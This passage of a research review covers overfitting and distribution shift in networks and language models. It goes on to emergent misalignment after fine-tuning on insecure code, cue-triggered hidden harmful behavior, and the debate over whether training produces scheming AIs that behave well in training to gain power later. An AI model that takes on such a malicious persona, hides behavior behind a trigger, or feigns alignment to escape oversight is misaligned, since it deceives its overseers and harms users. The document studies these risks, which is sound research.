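Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training labels, combined with many irrelevant input features, can reverse the relationship, so that models with higher accuracy on the original distribution have lower accuracy after a shift. *ODP-Bench* (2025) evaluates methods that estimate a model's accuracy on shifted data without labels. These methods failed on datasets with strong spurious correlations between groups and labels, but worked reasonably well on groups without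 such correlations. Miller's results therefore offer little reassurance about cases like Waterbirds.

### Minimum-norm fits under a shift

For linear regression, it is possible to calculate when a harmless fit becomes harmful. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, assume that the inputs change but the rule connecting them to the labels does not. If the variance of the k strong directions is multiplied by α and that of the weak directions by β, the error from fitting noise becomes, up to constants,

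σ² · (α·k/n + β·n/R_k).

For the earlier worked example with 10,000 weak directions, this is σ²·(0.05α + 0.01β), or 0.06σ² without a shift. If the weak directions vary ten times as much in the new data, it is 0.15σ², and if they vary a thousand times as much, it is about 10σ². The weak directions then vary as much as the strong ones, and the noise that the fit spread thinly across them affects every prediction.

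More weak directions make the fit less sensitive to β, because R_k is larger. The number of weak directions can also determine whether a shift raises or lowers the error. If the variance doubles in the strong directions and falls to a tenth in the weak ones, the error rises from 0.06σ² to about 0.10σ² with 10,000 weak directions, but falls from 0.55σ² to 0.15σ² with 200, as in the other version of the example.

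Mallinar and colleagues saw both kinds of shift when they fitted linear models exactly to CIFAR-10. Blurring the test images reduced the variance in weak directions and improved accuracy, while pixel noise increased that variance and reduced accuracy. Networks showed the same pattern when the inputs had more dimensions than there were training examples. When the inputs had fewer dimensions, as for ResNets trained on all of CIFAR-10, blurring and noise both raised the error, but blurring raised it less.

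Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, removed the assumption that the same directions are uncorrelated before and after the shift. They found that overfitting stays benign if the shift in the strong directions is limited and the total variance in the weak directions is not much larger in the new data than in the training data, however that variance is distributed among them.

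If the weak directions become much more important, methods that don't fit the training data exactly can also do poorly. In one of their examples, ridge regression with any penalty has an excess risk of at least order 1/√n. Principal component regression, which first estimates the strong directions and then fits only those, achieves 1/n. It does better because it gives the weak directions no coefficients, but this works only when the true pattern lies in the strong ones.

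The same description applies to a misleading cue. Suppose that bird type and background, each coded as ±1, agree in 95% of training images. The direction in which they vary together has a variance of 1.9, and the direction in which they differ has a variance of 0.1. If they disagree in 95% of new images, the two variances swap. Predictions then depend mainly on a direction that hardly varied in training, so the training data provided little evidence about its correct coefficient.

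### Very unfamiliar inputs

A common expectation is that networks behave erratically on inputs far from anything in their training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a calmer pattern in eight datasets of images and text. As inputs became less familiar, the networks' outputs moved toward a constant. This was usually close to the best answer that a model could give without seeing the input at all:

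f* = the value of f that minimizes the average of ℓ(f, yᵢ) over the training labels.

For a classifier trained on ten equally common classes, f* gives each class a probability of 10%. For a network trained with squared error, f* is the average label.

Kang and colleagues traced this behavior to the weights in each layer of a trained network, which respond mainly to the few directions in which the features of training inputs lie. The features of an unfamiliar input overlap less with those directions, so these features shrink from layer to layer. By the last layers, the output depends mostly on the network's constants, which happen to produce an answer close to f*.

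Developers can use this tendency to make a system more cautious. In one experiment, networks were trained to predict rewards, which were +1 for naming the correct class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class gives an average reward of −3.5, so declining is the best constant policy. A network that falls back to f* on strange inputs will therefore decline to answer them.

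Kang and colleagues found exceptions to this pattern, including adversarial inputs, and they do not fully know when it occurs. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) shows that the outputs of standard networks can "explode" far from the training data. It also proves that infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence on any dataset have bounded outputs, however far an input lies from the data, if they include at least one layer normalization, an operation that rescales the signals within a layer.

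*Exactness at Inference* (September 2026) accepts Kang's result as a counterexample to the view that networks diverge on unfamiliar inputs, and limits that view to regression networks without normalization or bounds on their outputs. But it argues that an incorrect but plausible constant output may be more dangerous than an absurdly large one, because people are less likely to notice the mistake.

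We cannot tell from training loss which of these behaviors to expect. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares networks that learn sin(x) from values of x between −π and π. One receives x, and another receives the pair (sin x, cos x). Their training losses are indistinguishable, but they behave differently outside the interval. For every new x, the second network receives a point on the same circle as its training inputs, so no input is really unlike the training data.

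Kang and colleagues found that networks tend to fall back on a cautious default answer, but this tendency offers little protection in cases like Waterbirds and CoinRun. A waterbird in a forest is a familiar kind of bird against a familiar background, and a coin in the middle of a level is an ordinary coin in an ordinary level. The networks' features still respond strongly to such inputs, so there is no reason to expect the default answer.

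## Language models trained to fit small datasets

Developers train language models in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict an enormous amount of text and rarely comes close to fitting that text exactly. In fine-tuning, it trains further on a much smaller dataset, often a few thousand examples, which a large model can fit almost perfectly. The model keeps most of what it learned in pretraining, so its behavior after fine-tuning depends on much more than the small dataset.

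### Why pretraining stops short of an exact fit

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that followed. An exact fit would make p equal to 1 for every token and the loss zero.

If each text appears only once, the model makes its predictions on every batch before it has trained on that batch, so the training loss is nearly the same as the test loss. Even an ideal predictor would have a loss well above zero, because many different words could follow a phrase like "she opened the," such as "door" or "letter." A model can get below that level only by memorizing particular passages, which usually takes repeated exposure.

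Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, measured how far a good model is from an exact fit. On 300 passages from Wikipedia, news and fiction, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had a perplexity of 13.1, compared with 1 for an exact fit. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the model's loss was about 2.57, and it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 13.

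### Repeated text

Large text collections contain many duplicates, and developers sometimes repeat high-quality sources on purpose. To study the effect of repetition, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained transformers on 100 billion tokens each. In the main runs, 90% of the tokens were new and the other 10% came from a small subset repeated many times. A model with 800 million parameters did worst when the subset contained 100 million tokens, or 0.1% of the total, and was repeated 100 times. It then predicted new text only about as well as a model half its size.

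Repeating a subset of the training text did little damage when the number of repetitions was either small or very large. Repeats made up 10% of the training in these runs, so a subset repeated 10,000 times had only a million tokens, which a large model can memorize with little of its capacity. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the damage is greatest when a model can just about memorize the subset but needs much of its capacity to do so. The worst results occurred where the loss on the repeated text approached zero, much as test error peaks at the interpolation threshold in smaller experiments. When repeats made up 90% of the training, the test loss of some models fell, rose and fell again within one run.

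Average loss understated some of the harm from repeated data. When 3% of the training data was repeated at the most harmful frequency, the models' test loss was no worse than that of models about 15% smaller. But on a paragraph of *Harry Potter* copied eleven times in a row, some did only as well as models a third of their size. Repetition had damaged induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence and copying what came next.

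More recent work examines training for several passes over limited data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) starts from a formula for the loss that models of different sizes reach on fresh text, then measures how much worse they do on repeated text. This extra loss grows more than proportionally with the number of repetitions, and faster still for larger models and smaller datasets. The model continues to learn from repeated tokens, but overfitting does more harm with every pass. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reaches a matching theoretical conclusion for linear regression. Hernandez and colleagues saw a recovery at very high repetition, but this does not conflict with the newer results, because the subset they repeated shrank as the number of repetitions grew.

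### Near-zero loss on 2,000 passages

Carlsson and colleagues deliberately went much further, fine-tuning pretrained models for 20 passes on 2,000 passages of fiction, each 256 tokens long, until the training loss was close to zero. They call this hyperfitting. The models then continued 300 unfamiliar texts using greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token. Human judges compared each continuation with the original author's, without any penalty for departing from the original wording.

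| Model | Judged at least as good as the original: before | After hyperfitting | Perplexity on the opening 32 tokens: before | After hyperfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 4.9% | 34.3% | 245 | 467 |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 17.1% | 45.2% | 34 | 545 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 25.6% | 42.9% | 36 | 389 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 34.4% | 52.4% | 29 | 255 |

The models became much better at writing long texts but much worse at predicting texts written by people. The perplexity of the 8-billion-parameter Llama on the complete passages rose from 13.1 to 103. This is harmful overfitting when judged by excess risk.

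The two results are compatible because hyperfitting made the models much more confident. The average probability Llama gave its top choice rose from 48% to 74%. In one passage, where the correct word after "Manchester" was "City", the original model gave "United" a probability of 42.3% and "City" 21.0%. After hyperfitting, the probabilities were 92.8% and 2.0%, which raised the loss on "City" from 1.6 to 3.9, even though "Manchester United" would also have been a good continuation. Neither word appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the model had learned these continuations in pretraining.

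The models mostly did not repeat memorized text. Fewer than 2% of the texts they generated shared a run of more than ten tokens with the fine-tuning data, and blocking such runs lowered Llama's score only from 42.9% to 41.2%.

Part of the improvement reflects a weak baseline, because ordinary models tend to repeat themselves under greedy decoding. Developers usually avoid this by choosing each token partly at random. With that method, the original 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 38.5%, about four percentage points below the hyperfitted version. TinyLlama's remaining gain was larger, from 21.1% to 34.3%.

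The final model also depended on the order of the training passages. Carlsson and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on the same passages, once with only two of them swapped and once with all of them shuffled. The resulting models differed in their most probable next token around 30% of the time. The fine-tuning data therefore left much of the models' behavior undetermined even with the loss near zero, yet the models produced ordinary prose.

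### Reinforcement learning on one problem

In reinforcement learning, a model tries answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reduced the training set to a single mathematics problem. At each step, the model wrote 1,024 solutions. A program gave a reward of 1 to solutions with the specified final answer and 0 to the rest.

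Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model pretrained heavily on mathematics. Training on one geometry problem raised the model's accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of 500 test problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, about the same as after training on 1,209 problems.

Within 100 steps, the model was solving the training problem almost every time, but its test scores continued to rise. Training on the geometry problem raised the average score by another 9.9 percentage points between steps 500 and 2,000, and training on a problem about wind pressure on a sail raised it by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540.

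By step 1,860, the model's answers to the sail problem mixed the correct calculation with long stretches of meaningless text in several languages. The model still wrote readable solutions to new problems and scored 74% on MATH500. The reward depended only on the final answer, so it did not constrain the reasoning, and a separate term in the objective encouraged varied output. Here, a perfect reward did not ensure sensible behavior even on the training input, and the strange behavior was confined to that input, somewhat like the narrow spikes that Haas and colleagues describe.

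A model can't learn much mathematics from one problem. Before training, Qwen could already do every step of the sail problem except the last, the cube root of 2,048, and it still gave 12.7 for that step in 57.8% of its attempts. Wang, Yang and colleagues conclude that training brought out abilities the model already had. Some of the improvement came from teaching it to present its answers in the required format. Training for 20 steps with no reward, using only the term that encourages varied output, raised MATH500 accuracy to 63.4%.

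The benefit also depends on the model. Training on the sail problem raised the six-benchmark average by 17.8 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model but by 1.5 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem can also improve results in physics, chemistry and biology.

Wang, Yang and colleagues also changed the answer that earned a reward. The supplied answer to the sail problem was 12.8, which is slightly wrong because the exact value rounds to 12.7.

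| Rewarded answer | Did the model learn to give it consistently? | Best MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8, as supplied | Yes | 74.8% |
| 12.7, more accurate | Yes | 73.4% |
| 4, clearly wrong | Yes | 57.0% |
| 929725, absurd | No | 64.4% |

The model fit the answers 12.8 and 4 equally well, but its test accuracy differed by almost 18 points between the two. Accuracy was higher after training on an absurd answer that the model never learned than on a wrong answer that it learned perfectly. All four trained versions still beat the untrained model's 36.0%. What the model learned therefore mattered more than whether it reached a perfect training score.

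### Harmful answers after training on insecure code

Some narrow training has much worse effects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The user had not asked for flawed code, and the answer gave no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment.

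The rate depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley's team picked afterward because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Two control datasets used the same programming tasks. One had secure code as the answers. The other kept the insecure code, but the users gave a legitimate reason for requesting it, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment. The second is especially informative because the model still learned to write the same flawed programs, and only the requests had changed.

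Dubiński and colleagues later trained the newer GPT-4.1 on the teaching control and again saw almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions. But when they worded the questions like the training requests, with a note that the answer was for a class and for legitimate purposes, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. The figure was 0.3% for GPT-4o and close to zero for GPT-4.1 trained on secure code. A stated good purpose therefore prevents most of the effect but not always all of it.

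Many models also don't show the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models with between 4 and 671 billion parameters. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both training runs, and three more did in one of the two. Larger models were generally more susceptible. When trained on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 gave significantly worse answers on the same benchmark, though many of its questions concern safety and harm, which are close to the subject of the training.

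### Why the behavior spreads

The leading explanation is that the model changes its idea of the character it is playing. In an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, Owain Evans, whose team discovered the effect, described two characters that would both write the insecure code. One is malicious in general, and the other is malicious about Python but kind and honest about everything else. Pretraining text contains many characters of the first kind and hardly any of the second, so the first character is the more probable explanation of the data.

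Suppose that pretraining makes a generally malicious character ten times as probable as a narrowly malicious one, and that both are equally likely to write the training answers. The ratio would still be ten to one after 6,000 examples. An ordinary helpful assistant starts out far more probable than either, but it would rarely hide a flaw in someone's code. If it did so one time in a hundred and the malicious characters always did, six examples would lower its probability relative to theirs by a factor of a trillion. If the users in the examples asked for flawed code to teach a class, the helpful assistant would write it too, so the examples would not make that character less probable.

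Fine-tuning does not literally perform this calculation. Evans stressed that nobody has a full explanation, since networks can also learn very specific behavior without generalizing it.

Measurements of models' internal activity support this account. In the OpenAI paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits that activity into separate directions that people can often interpret. One direction that became more active corresponded to a "toxic persona." Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

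The training data for those models covered eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with 6,000 questions in each. Training on incorrect answers produced broad misalignment in every subject, but training on correct answers to the same questions did not. The OpenAI team also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded bad answers. It also became misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned adopting a "bad boy" persona. A reward is a single number and carries very little information about what a malicious character is like, so the model had probably learned that before this training.

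In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for its origin. They found similar directions in four open models, and strengthening just one raised misalignment to as much as 62%. They then searched a million pretraining documents for text associated with these directions and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

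Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also produce extreme behavior. Evans's team fine-tuned a model on 90 personal facts, such as a favorite composer, that were individually innocuous but together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The model then identified itself as Hitler and expressed his political views, which the team had deliberately left out of the training data. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the dataset also contained 3,000 ordinary examples, and the persona appeared only when a question used the same unusual formatting instruction as the 90 facts.

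*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a rival explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training. This fits Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that the models best aligned at the start deteriorated most. But the OpenAI team found that fine-tuning on bad advice made a version of GPT-4o with no safety training about as misaligned as it made the standard version. Erosion also doesn't explain why fine-tuning on secure code or correct advice does so much less damage than fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice.

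The contrast is less clear with human-written data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment than the highest-rated ones, but both caused some. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is very sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. Its experiments induced misalignment but found no stable corresponding change inside the models.

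### Harmful behavior behind a cue

Misalignment can be hard to detect after an attempt to correct it. The OpenAI team used about 200 harmless examples to suppress it in a model trained on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* also found very rapid recovery at first, but notes that superficial features of a dataset can strongly affect such results.

Dubiński and colleagues found that after good data is mixed into training, a cue can still trigger harmful behavior. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when told to format its answers as Python strings.

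In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The fishing cue works somewhat like the backgrounds in Waterbirds, but it triggers a broad pattern of malicious answers. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that adding clean examples to a fixed set of poisoned ones can strengthen a hidden trigger.

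### Longer training and different data

Hyperfitted models trained for 20 passes over their data and reached near-zero loss, while Dubiński's models and Schreiber and Goldstein's became misaligned within a single pass over the insecure code. If close fitting were the main cause of misalignment, hyperfitted models should be among the most misaligned. Carlsson and colleagues asked judges about the quality of the hyperfitted models' text but did not test for malicious answers, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

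Experiments that vary the amount of training on the same harmful data are more useful. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and found that misalignment generally increased as the training loss fell. They then tried several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate to see whether a model could learn the advice equally well without becoming broadly misaligned, but none clearly reduced misalignment at the same or lower loss. They also cite work by Soligo and colleagues showing that training reaches a generally misaligned solution more easily than a narrow one.

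Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout one pass over 5,400 examples of insecure code. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code by step 8 of 40, when it was still no less aligned than the same model trained on secure code. Its alignment then fell sharply. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill. They could not save copies of GPT-4o during training, so they reduced its learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill.

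The misalignment has been described as a product of overtraining, but early stopping worked much less well when the training subject was closer to the harm being measured. Models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned after learning only 39% of the task on average, and no stopping point kept 90% of the skill without misalignment.

Additional passes over the training data seem to matter less than the first, though the evidence is limited. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports results for Llama-3.1-8B models fine-tuned on the outputs of misaligned teacher models. On questions close to the training tasks, 31.9% of answers were misaligned after one pass, 33.0% after two and 33.5% after three. With a different training method, the rate rose from 34.8% after one pass to 42.2% after three. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) tested a method that holds certain internal features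 in place during fine-tuning. The method prevented misalignment for one pass, but misalignment eventually returned when training continued.

More training therefore usually strengthens the effect of harmful data, and stopping early can prevent it. But the comparisons between datasets show that the kind of effect depends on the data's content. Similar training produced very different results for correct and incorrect advice, for secure and insecure code, and for insecure code with and without a stated teaching purpose. In each pair, the harmful version was the one a malicious character would explain best.

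These comparisons do not hold the final training loss exactly equal, and some datasets may be easier to fit than others. A stricter test would train one copy of a model on secure code and another on insecure code until both losses were close to zero, then ask both the same questions unrelated to code. If only the copy trained on insecure code gave malicious answers, close fitting could not be the cause.

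## The overfitting comparison in arguments about AI risk

People debating AI risk drew opposite conclusions from the experiments on exact fitting, years before anyone fine-tuned a language model on insecure code. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, saw double descent as a reason to expect larger networks to develop dangerous goals of their own. Nora Belrose and Quentin Pope cited the good predictions of overparameterized networks as a reason to reject a leading argument that AI systems will scheme.

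### Simplicity and learned optimizers

Hubinger's *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* explains the second descent by the number of exact fits available. At the interpolation threshold there may be only one realistic exact fit, so SGD ends up there. A larger network has many, and the implicit bias of SGD determines which one it reaches. Because test error falls as networks grow past the threshold, Hubinger concluded that this bias favors good solutions, and took it to be roughly a bias toward simple ones. A follow-up, *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), infers that among networks with zero training error, the larger ones are simpler.

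The safety concern is mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that internally search for whatever scores best on their own objective. A search procedure can be compact because one general method replaces many special rules. If larger networks find simpler solutions, scaling them up should make mesa-optimizers more likely. This bias toward simplicity might also give mesa-optimizers a simple substitute for the intended objective, and Hubinger suggested that it could even encourage deception.

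The argument depends on what "simple" means. Belkin's experiments measured norms, which are closer to smoothness, whereas a search procedure is compact if it has a short description. A commenter on the follow-up pointed out that a smooth function doesn't always have a short description. A long random series of gentle rises and falls is smooth but takes many bits to describe, while a tall square wave is abrupt but takes few. Penalizing large weights makes a network smoother without shortening its description, and rounding the weights shortens the description without making the network smoother. Even if trained networks and mesa-optimizers were both shown to be compressible, that shared property wouldn't establish that trained networks are mesa-optimizers.

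Better predictions also don't reliably indicate greater simplicity. In Hastie's least-squares example, the fit with 10 features per training example has a smaller norm than the fit with 2, but it predicts worse. Hubinger argues that if two hypotheses fit the data equally well and one generalizes better, Occam's razor implies that the one that generalizes better is simpler. This comes close to defining simplicity as whatever generalizes well, and by that definition a compact search procedure might not be simple.

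Another commenter doubted that search is compact inside a network. An ordinary network uses each layer's weights once per pass, so a search that repeats the same step needs a separate copy of that step for every repetition. The objection is weaker for language models that write out their reasoning, because each token they write becomes input for the next pass through the same weights.

Another objection was that developers normally stop training early, and larger models then improve steadily without any peak. Nakkiran's experiments mostly support this. Inductive biases could still matter under early stopping, but without a peak and a second descent, their effect is harder to separate from that of a closer fit. Hubinger also limited the claim about simplicity to networks with zero training error, which excludes most language model pretraining.

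### The counting argument and its parallel

Scheming means behaving well in training to gain power later for other ends. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* gives a counting argument for expecting it. A model that is not a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since nearly any such goal gives it a reason to behave well for now. So "more" schemers than non-schemers earn high reward, and training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith puts more trust in a "hazy" version, in which scheming deserves substantial weight because there seem to be many ways for it to arise, unless something about training works against it.

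*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, published in February 2024, applies the same reasoning to memorization. A function that predicts well has to be fairly specific, but one that only fits the training set can do anything elsewhere, so there are more functions of the second kind. The reasoning therefore implies that training should produce networks that memorize their data and fail on new inputs. Networks usually do better than that, so Belrose and Pope conclude that this form of argument is unsound.

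Their worked case is a network that learns to add two numbers between 0 and 9,999.

| Quantity | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible pairs of inputs | 100,000,000 |
| Possible sums | 19,999 |
| Functions from pairs to sums | 19,999^(100,000,000), or about 1.1 × 10^430,100,828 |
| Functions that fit 992 training problems exactly | about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 |

A function picked at random from the last row would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of answering each new problem correctly, so it would get about 5,000 of the remaining 100 million right (0.005%). Belrose and Pope found the share of these functions with more than 50% test accuracy too small for standard software to compute. That share is roughly 1 in 10^185,000,000 by the binomial formula. Yet trained networks generalize to new problems.

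Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) ran the experiment in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*. They trained transformers on addition datasets of many sizes and averaged more than 1,000 runs at each size. Once the training set reached about 415 problems, performance began to improve much faster with extra data. Counting the functions that fit the training data exactly cannot explain that change either, because one chosen at random has an expected accuracy of 0.005% with either 400 or 992 training problems.

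The parallel argument also implies that larger networks will generalize worse, since they can express more functions. Belrose and Pope reply that wider networks never do worse if developers adjust the starting weights and learning rate to the width. "Never" is too strong as a general rule, because Nakkiran found peaks in test error near the interpolation threshold, but the trend far beyond the threshold does contradict the implication. Networks can still represent functions that generalize badly, since researchers have deliberately trained networks to learn them.

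Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favor any. Its results depend on how one divides up the outcomes. For example, it gives each face of a die a one in six chance when the outcomes are the faces, but it implies that dice will nearly always come to rest tilted on an edge or a corner when the outcomes are the die's possible final orientations in space.

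They end by estimating the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less. Such a low estimate requires evidence that training avoids schemers, not just a refutation of one argument for scheming. They sketch some evidence of this kind, such as that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer would have to change its behavior abruptly when it noticed a chance to escape. But fine-tuned language models can turn malicious in response to a small cue, so this tendency doesn't prevent abrupt changes when the training data encourage them.

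Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, published a related argument in March 2024 after reading a draft of the essay. Turner argues that it is a mistake to count functions at all. A sound argument would have to be based on how much of parameter space leads to scheming, accounting for the many parameter settings that implement the same function. Turner considers this much harder than counting functions and concludes that existing counting arguments provide almost no evidence. This conclusion covers models that developers pretrain and then lightly adjust with human feedback, but it does not cover systems deliberately trained to act as autonomous agents, which developers now build routinely.

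### Counting algorithms instead of functions

Hubinger agreed that counting functions doesn't work, but replied that a good counting argument counts algorithms or parameter settings. Suppose some data points lie on a straight line. Only one linear function passes through them, while countless other functions match the points but differ from the line elsewhere. But many programs compute the line, because adding different irrelevant instructions to the shortest one gives different programs. A complicated function needs a longer program, which leaves less room for padding within the same total length, so fewer programs compute it than compute a simple function.

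A rough calculation shows how this reverses the result for addition. Suppose that before training, arbitrary tables of answers have a combined probability of one half, shared equally, and the rule for addition has a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, as if it took 500 bits to write down. Together, the tables start out about 10¹⁵⁰ times as probable as the rule. Each training problem eliminates all but one in 19,999 of the remaining tables but never eliminates the rule. After 35 problems the rule is more probable than all the remaining tables together, and after 992 it is more than 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ times as probable.

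Counting programs predicts that a learner will generalize, so the parallel with memorization does not refute the counting argument. However, the calculation only loosely models a neural network. Caballero's transformers needed over 400 problems before they began to improve rapidly.

Nobody has done the equivalent count for schemers. Hubinger said that the right space to count in would be the network's actual parameter space, but that researchers don't understand it well enough to count there effectively. Turner doubted that the earlier arguments had been about parameters at all, because Hubinger had spoken of only one "saint," or perfectly aligned model, while in parameter space endless different settings produce the same function. Hubinger answered that the phrase came from a very high-level talk. Belrose went further than Turner and rejected all indifference reasoning. Belrose thought a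 correct calculation would use the distribution from which developers draw a network's starting parameters, and would no longer be a counting argument.

A small part of that calculation is now possible. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, which Belrose wrote with Adam Scherlis, estimates how likely random starting parameters are to fall in the region around a trained network where behavior stays almost the same. For a language model with 31 million parameters, the estimate was about 1 in 10^360,000,000. For much of training, an image classifier poisoned to predict badly was in a more probable region than a clean one. This reversed at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned classifier's performance on held-out images deteriorated, and it ended in the less probable region.

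This result supports Hubinger's claim that it is better to count parameter settings than functions, but it does not show whether schemers or non-schemers would have the higher count. The method measures the region around one network, while an argument about scheming requires totals for all the schemers and all the non-schemers that training could reach. Scherlis and Belrose also think real training is unlikely to sample networks strictly in proportion to volume and loss. They mention detecting scheming as a hope for later work.

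### Does the failure carry over to goals?

Carlsmith replies to the parallel with an analogy. Bob went to a restaurant in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Knowing only this, we would think he probably chose a Chinese one. Then we learn that the week before, Bob chose a leisure activity in a town with 1,000 movie theaters, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and went golfing. Counting the options would have wrongly led us to expect a movie, but it's not clear that we should now expect Bob to avoid Chinese food. Similarly, learning that training avoids memorizers does not by itself show that it avoids schemers.

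Counting options failed much worse for neural networks than it does in the analogy with Bob. If Bob chose at random among all the leisure options, he would have a 9% chance of choosing golf, so that choice is a mild surprise. If training picked at random among exact fits, the chance of getting a network with over 50% accuracy on new additions would be about 1 in 10^185,000,000. Getting such a network is therefore decisive evidence that training is strongly biased toward some exact fits, so a bare count of options deserves less weight than it does for Bob. But that bias could favor schemers as easily as it could disfavor them.

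Carlsmith asks critics to name the property that training selects for and schemers lack. Similar behavior on training and test data doesn't qualify, because a schemer pursues the same goal in both. Simplicity may not qualify either, since a schemer's goal could be very simple. Carlsmith does think that scheming requires extra reasoning, and that this disadvantage outweighs the advantage of a simple goal.

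Belrose and Pope offer a second parody of the appeal to simple goals. Outside its training set, an overfitting network can do something very simple, such as always giving the same answer, so a preference for simplicity should favor overfitting. Carlsmith replied that matching the training data and then switching to a constant does not look simple at all. The addition example supports his reply, because such a function would have to store 992 separate answers, or about 14,000 bits, whereas the rule for addition takes a few lines of code and covers every case. The parody is based only on how simple the function is outside the training set and leaves out the information needed to fit the data.

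Carlsmith also notes that some arguments for scheming do not rely on counting final solutions. A model might first acquire a goal that merely correlates with reward, later come to understand its training, and then behave well to protect that goal. This depends on whether the model acquires its goals before it understands its training, which the memorization experiments do not address.

### Schemers that fit every example

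Steven Byrnes, commenting on the essay, identified a more basic difference between memorizers and schemers. If a model plans well, understands that it is in training, and wants only to make as much of the world as possible black, its best strategy is to give the right answers until it is free to act. The same is true for almost any other long-term goal, so a capable schemer fits all the training data whichever of these goals it has.

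In the addition example, each new problem eliminated nearly all the surviving tables, but new training examples do not eliminate a schemer that keeps behaving like an honest model. If schemers were ten times as probable as honest models beforehand, they would still be ten times as probable after a million examples on which both behave perfectly. Networks that learn addition show that they can use the evidence in their data, but here the data contain no evidence that distinguishes schemers from honest models.

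The CoinRun agents were not schemers in this sense. An agent that always runs right loses reward when the coin is elsewhere, so moving the coin in 2% of the levels could correct it. Byrnes agreed that such agents were far from capable of scheming, and doubted that the description fits current language models. Byrnes also accepted that counting arguments are evidence against a network learning to deceive and plan, because most networks can do neither. The argument for scheming starts from the assumption that training has already produced those abilities.

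The argument also needs a reason to expect an unwanted goal. Byrnes's reason is that a program containing the words "the goal is" followed by random bits is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness. This treats a goal as a separate part of the program, a view that Belrose and Pope call goal realism and reject. They think a model learns many habits for different situations, and a goal is a label that people put on the resulting behavior. Carlsmith objected that people do have explicit goals that explain what they do. For example, someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there. A system that plans in that way would fit Byrnes's picture better than a collection of habits does, but its goal would not have to be random, because training could shape it too.

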